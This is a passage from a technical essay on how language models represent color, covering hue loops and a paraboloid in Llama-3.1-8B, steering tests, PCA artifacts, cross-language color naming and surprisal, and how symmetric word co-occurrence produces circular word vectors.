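In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found both hue and lightness in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the colors as lying on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. A bowl fits color better than a ring does because its circular cross-sections shrink to a point at the bottom, just as hue differences shrink when colors approach black. But hue differences also shrink toward white and gray, and a surface has only two dimensions, so hue, lightness and saturation cannot all vary independently on it.

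Bhalla and colleagues used about 900 hex codes, not color words. Each prompt had the form "The hex code #9B081A is for the color", and they took the hidden state of the last token at layer 19 of 32. Because the prompts used hex codes, the same doubt applies to the paraboloid as to the earlier circles from number codes. For color phrases in the same model, Loyola and colleagues found only a weak match with CIELAB. Bhalla and colleagues judged the shape from a PCA plot and did not score it against CIELAB or human ratings.

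The prompt probably helps explain why color structure is visible so late in the model. Singh and Chopra recorded the last token of the code itself and found that the circle weakened toward the output. In the study by Bhalla and colleagues, the last token is always "color", and the next word is likely to be a color name. Keeping the color in the hidden state would therefore help the model predict the next word. The vectors may also group codes by the name the model is about to produce, so the bowl could reflect similarity between the names as well as between the colors.

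### Steering between hues

Bhalla and colleagues also used steering, which means changing the hidden states, to see whether the predicted color names would change accordingly. They divided the codes into five to ten groups of equal width in hue and averaged each group's hidden states in a space of principal components that kept 90% of the variation. They then placed five to ten points on a straight line between each average and the next. They subtracted the average of all the colors from each point and added the result to the layer-19 hidden state of one fixed prompt. They tracked the probability of seven words as the next token: *red*, *orange*, *yellow*, *green*, *blue*, *indigo* and *purple*.

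The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path. This establishes that the differences between the groups of hidden states affect which color the model names, so the hue structure influences the output as well as being detectable in the vectors.

The result does not establish that the model uses a circle. Even if the group averages had no hue geometry and were all equally far from one another, moving from the red average to the orange one and then to the yellow one would make *orange* more likely and then *yellow*, because the researchers chose that order. The description of the path also mentions no step from the last group back to the first. If there was none, the experiment did not test whether the hues form a loop.

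A path that skips a hue, such as one from red to yellow, would be more informative. If six hues were evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, the midpoint between red and yellow would be 0.5 from orange and 0.87 from both red and yellow, so steering to it should make *orange* likely. If all the averages were equally far apart, the midpoint would be closer to red and yellow than to orange. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes direct paths between pairs of concept values and curved paths that follow the fitted shape. Its direct paths replace the whole hidden state, while its curved paths change only 64 principal components. A test for color should change the same part of the hidden state on both kinds of path.

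Smooth changes in the output also don't show that the model represents hue as a continuous scale. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the hidden states for weekdays around a ring in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother change. A smooth response to steering at a late layer can therefore coexist with steps at earlier layers, and Bhalla and colleagues steered only at layer 19.

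Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose vectors would lie between those of two weekdays. Times of day moved the vectors by at most 6.3° around the ring, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much. Neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Neither expressions of uncertainty nor ordinary web text filled the gaps.

Color is a better candidate for a continuous ring, because there are real colors between the named hues, each with its own code. But tracking only seven color words can't show whether steering reaches those intermediate colors. Halfway from green to blue, a model might divide probability between the words *green* and *blue*, or it might represent a blue-green. In both cases the probability of *green* could fall while that of *blue* rises. Finding that *teal* or *turquoise* became likely at the midpoint would be evidence of an intermediate hue.

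### How a projection can hide or create a circle

Both the loop of names and the paraboloid appeared in PCA plots, which keep only a few of thousands of dimensions. PCA picks the dimensions along which the vectors vary most, and these depend on which colors the researcher includes. A hue circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced colors has a variance of 0.5 along each of its two dimensions. If the colors' lightness has a variance above 0.5, lightness becomes the first component. A two-dimensional plot then shows lightness and one dimension of the hue circle. The circle is still in the vectors, but the plot shows it edge-on, so hues on opposite sides of the circle can overlap.

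When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that gave both a time and a day, the first component mostly represented the time, and the ring of weekdays lay in the second and third. A plot of only the first two components would not have shown the ring. Adding many light, dark and gray colors to a set of hues could likewise move a hue loop to later components, so the filter that Modell and colleagues used made such a loop easier to see.

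A flat plot can also make a loop look more regular than it is. Weekdays and months in the model Mistral 7B look circular in the first two components, but Modell and colleagues found that both loops weave up and down in the third. They suggest that bending is useful because later layers rely heavily on linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a vector's numbers. A linear readout of hue h from a flat circle can produce only a wave with one peak, A cos(h − h₀), plus a constant, so it can't be high for both red and green and low for both yellow and blue. Adding cos 2h as a third coordinate makes that possible, and the loop then rises and falls twice as it goes around.

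PCA can also bend an open sequence into an arch, the same horseshoe that a ceiling on ratings can produce in multidimensional scaling. It takes only four hues to show how. Suppose red, orange, yellow and green form a sequence in which neighbors are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart and all other pairs are 2 apart, as if people or models treated everything beyond the nearest neighbor as equally different. The best two-dimensional map in classical scaling, which is equivalent to PCA, has these coordinates:

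| Hue | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| red | −0.97 | 0.61 |
| orange | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| yellow | 0.60 | −0.61 |
| green | 0.97 | 0.61 |

The first dimension orders the hues. The second separates the two ends of the sequence from the middle, which bends the sequence into a U. On this two-dimensional map, red is 1.95 from green and 1.99 from yellow, so the sequence seems to turn back toward its start. In the original distances, red is equally far from both. The map differs because it leaves out the part of the distance that lies along the third dimension.

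This effect, which psychologists call the Guttman effect, is well known in other fields. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyzes it in voting records from the US House of Representatives and mentions a study of Belgian ecology in which a single gradient that closely followed altitude produced a horseshoe. In linguistics, *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling* (2020) discusses a horseshoe with the functions "specific known" and "free choice" at its ends, and recommends reading it as one dimension of variation.

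The gap between the ends distinguishes a loop from an arch. In a hue loop, purples and pinks should connect blue to red in steps about as short as those elsewhere, both in the original vectors and on the map. A real loop can look like an arch if the names include few purples or the filter removes the pinks, so these colors need as much coverage as the greens and blues.

Using all the dimensions would avoid these distortions, but it would also include every other difference between the names. Modell and colleagues report that they generally had to project the vectors into a few dimensions before the vectors looked isometric to a simple shape. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because these often contain clear structure. The hue loop is therefore one part of the model's arrangement of color names, and "weakly plausible" describes how well that part alone fits a circle.

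Bhalla and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state into many features with only a few active at a time, and then grouped features that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This procedure used no color labels, but it produced separate groups for color, temperature and political bias. The result makes it less likely that the color structure exists only in a carefully chosen projection. It does not test whether the hues close into a loop. Individual features responded to limited ranges of hue, so no single feature contained the whole color structure.

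## Uneven color naming and uneven alignment

A hue loop made of color words has points only for colors that a language names. Languages have many names for some parts of the color solid and few for others. Some color words also align with CIELAB better than others, which may be related to this uneven naming.

### How names divide the color solid

Abdou and colleagues took the naming data behind their scores from *The color lexicon of American English* (Lindsey and Brown, 2014), which sorted the 122 terms that people used into 20 categories. Eleven are the basic color categories, and most of the other nine lie on the borders between them, where speakers agreed less on what to call a color. When Lindsey and Brown allowed only basic terms, speakers used them to name these border colors too.

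Speakers also followed two naming patterns. In one, green borders blue. In the other, *teal* is a category between them, and people also agree on the names *peach*, *lavender* and *maroon*. More women than men followed the second pattern. The number of categories between green and blue therefore varies within American English, and a model trained on text from many writers presumably learns a mixture of the two patterns.

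Mylonas and colleagues counted the names needed to cover the whole color solid in different languages. They trained a program on free naming of 600 colors to predict the most likely name for each of 7,072 colors, and kept the names it predicted for at least four colors. This gave 47 names for American English, 32 each for British English and Greek, 27 for French and 7 for Himba. Nine American English names for bluish colors, from *navy blue* to *turquoise*, correspond to the single Himba word *burou*.

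The table sorts the 47 American English names roughly by region.

| Region | Single words | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| reds | red, coral, salmon, burgundy, maroon | none |
| oranges, browns and yellows | orange, peach, brown, tan, beige, cream, mustard, yellow | pale yellow |
| greens | green, olive, sage, chartreuse | light green, dark green, forest green, olive green |
| blue-greens | turquoise, aquamarine, aqua, teal, cyan | dark teal |
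| blues | blue | light blue, sky blue, navy blue |
| purples | purple, lavender, lilac, mauve, periwinkle | light purple, dark purple |
| pinks and magentas | pink, rose, magenta, fuchsia | none |
| black, white and gray | black, white, gray | dark gray |

Blue stands out because it has only one single-word name, so a study limited to single words gets one data point for all the blues and five for the reds. Allowing compound names adds points, but every added blue name contains the word *blue*, which makes the vectors similar for a reason other than color.

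Color categories also differ in size. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on color and emotion, cites an estimate that green and blue together cover half of color space. Each warm category covers a smaller area. MIT News reports that the warm and cool regions of an 80-color chart are about equally large, but most languages divide the warm region more finely.

### Surprisal and the need to talk about colors

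The chart comes from Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, who measured how much a color word tells a listener. In their imagined game, a speaker names a chip and the listener has to work out which one it is. The surprisal of chip c is

S(c) = Σ_w P(w | c) log₂ [1 / P(c | w)]

Here P(w | c) is the share of speakers who use word w for chip c. P(c | w) is the probability a listener assigns to chip c after hearing w, if all chips were equally likely beforehand. The unit is the bit, and each additional bit means twice as many chips to choose from.

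Suppose there are only four chips. All speakers call three of them *red*, *yellow* and *blue*, but half call the fourth *teal* and half call it *blue*. The word *blue* then refers to the blue chip two-thirds of the time and to the fourth chip one-third of the time.

| Chip | What people call it | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | 0 |
| yellow | yellow | 0 |
| blue | blue | log₂(3/2) = 0.58 |
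| teal | half *teal*, half *blue* | ½ log₂ 1 + ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 |

Surprisal rises with disagreement over a chip's name and with the size of the color category. If everyone calls the same 16 chips *green* and never uses the word for anything else, each of those chips still has a surprisal of 4 bits.

Gibson and colleagues tested English speakers in the United States, Spanish speakers in Bolivia and the Tsimane', an Amazonian people who live by farming, hunting and foraging. When people could use any words they liked, the average surprisal was 3.80 bits in English, 3.86 in Bolivian Spanish and 4.88 in Tsimane'. This means that a listener who hears an English color word is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 14 equally likely color chips, while a listener who hears a Tsimane' word is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 29.

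Warm chips (red, pink, orange, yellow and brown) had lower surprisal than blues and greens in all three languages. The same pattern appeared in the 110 languages of the World Color Survey. This partly reflects the smaller size of the warm categories, since a finely divided region has lower surprisal almost by definition.

Gibson and colleagues looked for an explanation of the difference in 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the most noticeable objects. Objects tended to be warm in color and backgrounds cool. The more often a color belonged to an object instead of a background, the lower its surprisal, with a correlation of −0.57 for English. They conclude that people name warm colors more precisely because they more often need to talk about warm-colored things. They acknowledge that the influence could also run the other way, since fruits may have evolved warm colors because primates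 notice them.

Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, estimated how often people need to mention each color, separately for 130 languages. They had no recordings of conversation, so they worked backward from each word's focal color, the chip that speakers pick as its best example. Their theory treats a vocabulary as an efficient compression of color space, in which a word's focal color is the average of the colors it covers, weighted by how often people need to mention each one.

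For instance, suppose a word covers three chips in a row, at positions 1, 2 and 3. If people needed to mention all three equally often, the focal color would be at 2. A focal color at 2.5 means that people mention chip 3 more often than chip 1. Many weightings would fit, so Twomey and colleagues choose the most even one, which here gives the chips needs in the ratio 1 : 2.3 : 5.3.

The estimated need, averaged over the languages, varied up to 36-fold between chips. It was high for bright yellows and reds, and low for browns and for pastel blues and greens. Using these estimates instead of assuming equal need also gave better predictions of where focal colors lie and how the words divide the chart.

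Browns complicate the contrast between warm and cool colors, because Gibson and colleagues count them among the warm colors that people name precisely, while Twomey and colleagues find that people have little need to mention them. The link between people's need to mention a color and what they write about it is also indirect, because most of the 130 languages are unwritten and a speaker who needs to mention a ripe fruit can often name the fruit without its color. These results make it plausible that English text contains more information about some colors than about others, but they do not measure the difference.

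### Alignment color by color

Abdou and colleagues found that language models' representations of warm color words matched CIELAB better, on average, than those of cool ones. This held across models and kinds of context. The difference resembles the one in human color naming, and they suggest that the models pick up the human bias toward warm colors from the statistics of text.

Their two methods support this conclusion to different degrees. In the linear-probe test, the predictions were worst for chips that most people call *green* or *blue*. But that test gives chips with the same names the same vector. If everyone called 40 chips *green*, the probe would predict the same color for all 40. Even if that color were in the middle of the group, the correct chip would on average be about the 20th closest to it. In a category of six chips, it would be about the third or fourth closest. Large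 categories therefore score worse even if the model's vectors for the words are perfect.

The same problem affects the link with surprisal. Predictions were somewhat worse for chips with higher surprisal in every model and kind of context, with rank correlations between 0.12 and 0.17. Abdou and colleagues interpret high surprisal as low agreement among speakers, and suggest that the word vectors reflect this low agreement. Larger categories could also produce the correlation, because their chips have higher surprisal and are harder to tell apart. The link is weak in any case, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks.

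The comparison of rankings by Kendall's τ avoids this problem because it uses one vector and one centroid for each word. Its weakness is the number of words. The 18 terms are:

- *red*, *maroon*, *brown*, *orange*, *pink*, *yellow* and *peach*
- *green*, *olive*, *turquoise*, *aqua* and *blue*
- *purple*, *violet* and *lavender*
- *black*, *white* and *gray*

The comparison is therefore between about seven warm words and five cool ones, or eight cool ones if the purples are included. Each word's τ comes from ranking only 17 others. Random rankings of that length would give τ values centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is more than half of the best average τ in the study. The scores are also not independent, since the similarity of *red* and *orange*, for example, affects both words' rankings.

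*Violet*, *purple* and *orange* were also among the best-aligned words. *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* describes red and yellow as the warm colors and blue and green as the cool ones, which leaves purple in neither group. It is more careful to say that words for greens and blues align poorly, at least among these 18.

### Fixed phrases and grammar

Abdou and colleagues also asked which features of a color term's use in text are associated with good alignment. They recorded how often each term occurs in Common Crawl, which words accompany it and what grammatical roles it plays. They then fitted regressions with each term's τ as the outcome.

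| Feature of the color term | Reported link with alignment |
|---|---|
| occurs in fixed phrases | worse |
| fills many different grammatical roles | better |
| attaches to many different words | better |
| often modifies a noun directly ("a red skirt") | better |
| belongs to many different parts of speech | no clear link |
| is often an adjective | no clear link |
| often follows a form of *be* ("the banana is yellow") | no clear link |

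In fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", the color word gives little or no information about how something looks. If such phrases make up much of a color word's use, its vector reflects armies and epidemics as well as the color.

However, the sign of this result is puzzling. The researchers measure how much a word occurs in fixed phrases by an entropy, which is low when the word keeps occurring with the same few words, and they report a negative coefficient for it. Taken literally, this means that words that occur with a wider variety of other words align worse. Their conclusion follows only if they reversed the scale before fitting the regression. The result for attachment is consistent with their stated conclusion, since a word in fixed phrases attaches to fewer different words.

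As the last row of the table shows, words that occur more often in sentences such as "the banana is yellow" did not align measurably better, even though such sentences state a color outright and might seem especially useful for learning about color from text. People may have little reason to write that bananas are yellow, and when they do use this construction, it may be because the color is unusual.

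All of these links rest on the same 18 words. Three models and three kinds of context would give 162 alignment scores but only 18 different values of each textual feature. The regressions account for differences between models but, as described, not for the nine scores for *red* belonging to one word. The ranking of the words was largely stable across models, so the repeated scores add little information. If each word's nine scores were identical, treating them as separate observations would make the standard errors a third of the correct size. The researchers also tried eight features in all, including word frequency, on words that differ in many other ways. The links are best treated as hypotheses to test on a larger vocabulary.

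### Phrases with and without a basic color term

The newer study by Loyola and colleagues uses longer descriptions, which supply many more data points. The researchers split the 4,677 English descriptions in MLMC, their set of mostly plain color descriptions, into those that contain one of the eleven basic color terms (such as "bright red") and those that don't (such as "dull teal"). The table gives each group's centered kernel alignment (CKA) with CIELAB.

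| Model | Basic term: peak | Basic term: last layer | No basic term: peak | No basic term: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

For four of the models, the first group has 2,916 descriptions and the second has 1,761. For Gemma-2-2B, each group has only 27, so that row provides little evidence.

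The difference is large and similar in every model. Loyola and colleagues argue that it arises because perceptual structure emerges mainly when a description names a standard color category. But shared wording, which can raise the score at layer 0, could also produce much of the difference. All 2,916 descriptions in the first group contain at least one of eleven basic color terms. If the terms were equally common, about one pair of descriptions in eleven would share one. Descriptions such as "shark skin" don't draw on such a small set of words.

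A simple case shows how much shared words can contribute. Let every description contain one of six hue words, whose colors are evenly spaced on a circle. Let the vectors of the six words be at right angles to one another, so the model places *red* no closer to *orange* than to *green*. If each description takes its vector and its color entirely from its hue word, CKA in its simplest version is

6 / √(18 × 5) ≈ 0.63

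This score exceeds every peak in the table, although the vectors contain no hue order. Real descriptions would score lower, because they contain other words and because people use *green* for many shades. Still, a model could reach a peak of 0.31 to 0.41 without having learned which basic colors are neighbors.

The layers at which the peaks occurred also fit this explanation. For descriptions with a basic term, the peaks came at layer 0 or 1, where shared words should have the strongest effect. For the others, the peak came at layer 3 in Qwen, layer 6 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 27 in Mistral. A phrase such as "shark skin" suggests a gray only when a reader combines the two words, which a model cannot do at layer 0. However, Mistral's curve was nearly flat and peaked at only 0.09, so the location of its peak may mean little.

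The second group is also a mixture of object names and words such as *teal*, which Lindsey and Brown found to be a category that many speakers agree on. So the group's low average does not show that models represent *teal* or *lavender* poorly. A separate score for single-word color names outside the basic eleven would help show whether they do.

One could measure color structure without the help of the basic terms by scoring the descriptions that contain *green* separately from those that contain *blue*, and so on. All the descriptions in a group share the same basic word, so a model could not use it to distinguish the shades. To score well, the model would have to place "forest green" nearer to "dark green" than to "light green", for example. Repeated modifiers such as *dark* would still help, so the comparison would also need to control for those.

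### Words with other meanings

Many color words also have other meanings. Of the 18 terms, *orange*, *peach* and *olive* also name fruits, *violet* and *lavender* name flowers, and *turquoise* names a stone. *Blue* can mean sad, and *green* can mean inexperienced or good for the environment. In a static embedding, a word's position therefore depends partly on how often people use it in its other senses.

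These other meanings don't always make alignment worse. *Violet* and *lavender* are both flowers and both purples, and *orange* and *peach* are both fruits and both warm colors, so texts about gardens and food would bring the right words together even if no one used them for colors. This could be one reason *violet* aligns so well, although no one has separated the effect of the flower sense from that of the color sense. The fruit sense of *olive* makes its alignment worse by moving it toward *orange* and *peach* and away from *green*.

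Abdou and colleagues placed each color word in templates that make its color meaning clear, such as "the skirt is violet", but these did not improve the best τ for BERT (0.24 with templates, 0.26 with random sentences) or ELECTRA (0.23 and 0.25). The templates gave the best results only with the linear probe. Either the words' other meanings matter less than they seem to, or a model's vector for *violet* still partly reflects the flower even when the sentence describes a skirt.

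### Red and green in the same sentences

Two color words can also become linked in text because people use them to contrast things. Gibson and colleagues observed this kind of contrast when they showed people two objects that differed only in color, one after the other, and asked them to name each. English speakers often added a color word, and did so more for the second object, which they could contrast with the first. Four of the eight pairs were red and green: tomatoes, apples, bell peppers and baskets.

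The researchers chose the objects, so these pairs don't measure how often people mention red and green together. But apples, tomatoes and peppers come in both colors, and people who write about them use *red* and *green* in the same sentences and with the same nouns. Traffic lights and Christmas decorations also pair the two colors. A method that learns vectors from neighboring words could therefore place *red* and *green* close together, although the pure screen colors are about 171 units apart in CIELAB.

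Few natural objects are blue, as Gibson and colleagues point out, so people may have fewer occasions to distinguish a blue object from a similar one that is teal or purple. This lack of contrasts could contribute to the poor alignment of words for greens and blues. This is a guess, but counting the pairs of color words that people apply to the same noun could test it directly.

### Spacing, clustering and displacement

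Uneven naming can change a hue circle in three ways. One is uneven spacing, where the words lie at the right places on the circle but leave larger gaps in some regions. American English would give such a circle many points near orange and few near blue. The distances between words are still correct, so adding words or choosing different ones would fill the gaps.

When color words cluster, the words for a group of similar colors lie closer together than the colors do, and the gaps around the group become wider. Compounds of *green* or *blue* could cluster this way because they share a word. A displaced word is in the wrong place, though the others may be in the right one. It can lie off the circle, as *orange* would if its fruit meaning added a separate dimension, or too close to the word for a distant hue, as *red* might be to *green*.

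Dividing the distance between two vectors by the distance between their colors distinguishes these effects. The examples below use a circle of radius 1 and measure both distances in a straight line.

| Effect | Example | Vector distance ÷ color distance |
|---|---|---|
| uneven spacing | words at 0°, 30°, 60° and 180°, each at its own hue | 1 for every pair |
| clustering | greens at 90°, 120° and 150° move to 110°, 120° and 130°; yellow stays at 60° | 0.34 between neighboring greens; 1.63 from yellow to the nearest green |
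| displacement | *orange* moves 1 unit off the circle in a new dimension | 1.41 to a hue 60° away; 1.12 to the opposite hue; 1 for pairs without *orange* |

With real color words, the ratios also depend on how one measures the colors. A study of models that process images shows why this matters. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed three such models pictures of colored shapes in 100 hues evenly spaced in HSV. For each hue, they averaged the vectors that the vision part of the model passes to its language part, then subtracted the average over all hues. The resulting vectors formed a closed loop, but those for the hues that English speakers call *green* were bunched together. The arrangement was similar in all three models, with correlations of at least 0.93 between their similarity tables.

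Savietto and colleagues at one point attribute the bunching to the language part of the models, which works with separate words, but they leave the cause open in their conclusions. The uneven spacing of HSV is a simpler possible explanation. At full saturation, the step from 90° to 120° in HSV hue covers only 19 units in CIELAB, while the step from 30° to 60° covers 74. A model with human-like distances would therefore also bunch the greens when plotted against HSV. The bunching counts as clustering in the sense above only if it exceeds what CIELAB or human similarity ratings predict.

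The models' behavior followed the vectors more closely than it followed HSV. When the models judged which of several colored squares looked most like a target, their confidence in their answers correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with similarity between the vectors and at 0.60 to 0.66 with HSV distance. A comparison with CIELAB distance could show how much of this advantage comes from the faults of HSV.

A model that processes images can have separate vectors for a hundred hues, including many that people call *green*. A text-only model with one static vector for *green* can show clustering only through additional names, such as "forest green" and "light green", which share a word. Single words such as *sage*, *olive* and *chartreuse* avoid the shared word but have other meanings, since *sage* is also an herb and *chartreuse* a liqueur. A study that uses both kinds of name could separate clustering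 from displacement better than one that uses either kind alone.

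## How symmetric word statistics would produce a circle

A hue loop in a language model could come from a regularity in how often people write color words near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that word vectors form a circle if the co-occurrence of any two words depends only on how far apart they are on a closed scale. The months of the year come close to meeting this condition in English text. The paper names the color wheel as another closed scale but tests only times and places.

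### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word. Each entry compares Pᵢⱼ, the probability of finding words i and j near each other, with PᵢPⱼ, the probability if people placed words at random:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This table is the normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*. An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Moderate values are close to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that Huh and colleagues applied to pairs of pixels. For example, a pair that occurs together three times as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 1.10. But PMI falls to minus infinity for words that never occur together, whereas M* stays between −2 and 2. In the study of months, "near" meant within 16 words, and closer pairs counted more.

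Word2vec, a widely used method for learning static embeddings, adjusts word vectors until words that occur together have a large dot product and random pairs have a small one. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its training objective with an approximation that is accurate for short vectors, and chose weights that make every pair of words count equally. Training then amounts to minimizing

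‖WWᵀ − M*‖²

where each row of W is the vector of one word. Since WWᵀ contains the dot products of all pairs, the vectors fit best when their dot products match M*.

The match can't be exact when the vectors have, say, 200 dimensions and there are 10,000 words. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation keeps the eigenvectors of M* with the largest positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the list grows or shrinks. If vₖ(i) is the number for word i in the kth eigenvector, and λₖ is the eigenvalue, the vector for word i is

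wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), √λ₃ v₃(i), …)

apart from a rotation of the whole space. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and the largest eigenvalues supply the coordinates that vary most.

The simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. After training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo". Vectors calculated directly from M* solved 66.3%, while vectors calculated the same way from PMI solved only 8.4%. The proof does not cover large language models, so experiments are needed to show whether their hidden states follow the same pattern.

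### Six hue words with symmetric counts

Translation symmetry is the assumption that, for words on some underlying scale,

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × C̃(distance between i and j)

where C̃ can be any well-behaved function. If the months have this symmetry, January and February exceed chance by the same factor as November and December. The words themselves can differ in frequency, because the condition concerns only the ratio to chance. *Red* could be far more common than *purple* without breaking it. On a closed scale of evenly spaced words, translation symmetry is the same property as the rotation invariance defined earlier for perceived differences, applied here to word counts.

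The table below shows invented values of M* for six equally spaced hue words. These values mean that neighboring hues occur together 1.86 times as often as chance predicts, hues two places apart 1.22 times as often, and opposite hues 1.11 times as often.

| | red | orange | yellow | green | blue | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| orange | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
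| yellow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| blue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| purple | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves.

To check this, take a cosine wave that completes one cycle around the hues: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. Multiplying it by the matrix gives each hue a weighted sum of its own number and those of the other hues. For red, the sum is

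1 + 0.6(0.5 + 0.5) + 0.2(−0.5 − 0.5) + 0.1(−1) = 1.3

For orange, it is

0.5 + 0.6(1 − 0.5) + 0.2(−1 + 0.5) + 0.1(−0.5) = 0.65

Both results are 1.3 times the number the hue started with, and the same holds for the other four. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.3. The sine wave is the same wave moved a quarter of a turn, so it has the same eigenvalue. For a wave with k cycles, the eigenvalue is

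λₖ = 1 + 1.2 cos(60°k) + 0.4 cos(120°k) + 0.1 cos(180°k)

| Cycles around the hues | Eigenvalue | What it adds to the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | the same number for every word |
| 1 | 1.3 (twice) | a circle of radius 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.3 (twice) | a circle of radius 0.32, which the hues go around twice |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.13 and −0.13 in alternation |

The largest eigenvalue, 2.7, belongs to a constant list. It shifts all six words equally, and subtracting their average vector (centering) removes it. The pair at 1.3 is then the largest. Scaling the two waves to length 1 and multiplying them by √1.3 gives a hue at angle θ the coordinates

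(√(2 × 1.3/6) cos θ, √(2 × 1.3/6) sin θ) ≈ (0.66 cos θ, 0.66 sin θ)

These are points on a circle, in hue order and 60° apart. Nothing in the calculation refers to how colors look.

The circle is only part of the arrangement, because the smaller waves add to the distances between words.

| Places apart | Distance on the circle | Distance in all dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
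| 3 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

Opposite hues are twice as far apart as neighbors on the circle but only 1.5 times as far apart in the full space, so a two-dimensional plot makes the vectors look more like a plain circle than they are.

Symmetry alone does not put the hues in the right order, either. Suppose the entries were 0.2 for neighbors, 0.1 for hues two places apart and 0.8 for opposites, as if people mostly mentioned complementary colors together. The matrix would still be circulant, but the largest eigenvalue after centering would be 1.5, for the waves with two cycles. In a two-dimensional plot, *red* would coincide with *green*, *orange* with *blue* and *yellow* with *purple*. The familiar circle appears only if co-occurrence also falls with distance in a way that gives the one-cycle waves the largest eigenvalue after centering.

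### Ripples and open-ended scales

For calendar and historical time, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially, as e^(−distance/σ), where σ sets how fast it falls. On a closed scale with many words, the wave with k cycles then has an amplitude proportional to

√[2σ / (1 + π²σ²k²)]

if the whole scale has a length of 2. Slow waves are therefore always the largest, which is why two-dimensional plots show a plain loop. But the two-cycle wave has at least half the amplitude of the one-cycle wave, whatever the value of σ. Adding it as a third coordinate makes the loop rise and fall twice, like the edge of a Pringles potato chip.

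Modell and colleagues saw such bends in a language model's representations of weekdays and months, and suggested that the bends help the model's later layers. In the theory described here, word counts produce the bends whether or not the model uses them. The bends can still be useful because faster waves carry finer detail, and a linear probe for position on the scale becomes more accurate as it uses more of these waves.

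Historical years lie on an open-ended scale, with the first and last years far apart, so the rows of the matrix no longer wrap around. With exponential decay the eigenvectors are still waves, apart from a constant, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles. The first rises through most of the scale, separating early years from late ones. The second separates the middle from both ends. Plotted against each other, these two eigenvectors form an arch, the same shape that PCA produced from an open sequence of four hues.

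The eigenvalues help tell an arch from a loop. A symmetric loop has two equal eigenvalues for each number of cycles, except for waves that alternate between neighbors, while an open-ended scale has no such pairs. With σ = 1, for example, the scale's first eigenvalue is 2.3 times its second, and its first wave covers about 65% of a cycle. That wave passes its peak before the end of the scale, so the two ends of the arch curl slightly toward each other and can look like a nearly closed loop.

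### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The month counts followed the exponential curve closely, except for how often a month occurs near itself. This exception doesn't change the order of the eigenvalues, because changing every diagonal entry by the same amount shifts them all equally. The word vectors formed the predicted circle, as did the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". When the researchers treated each date as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

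The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve in both the word vectors and Gemma's hidden states. The curve in the word vectors had kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those years. Gemma, which processes years digit by digit, instead had similar hidden states for years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835.

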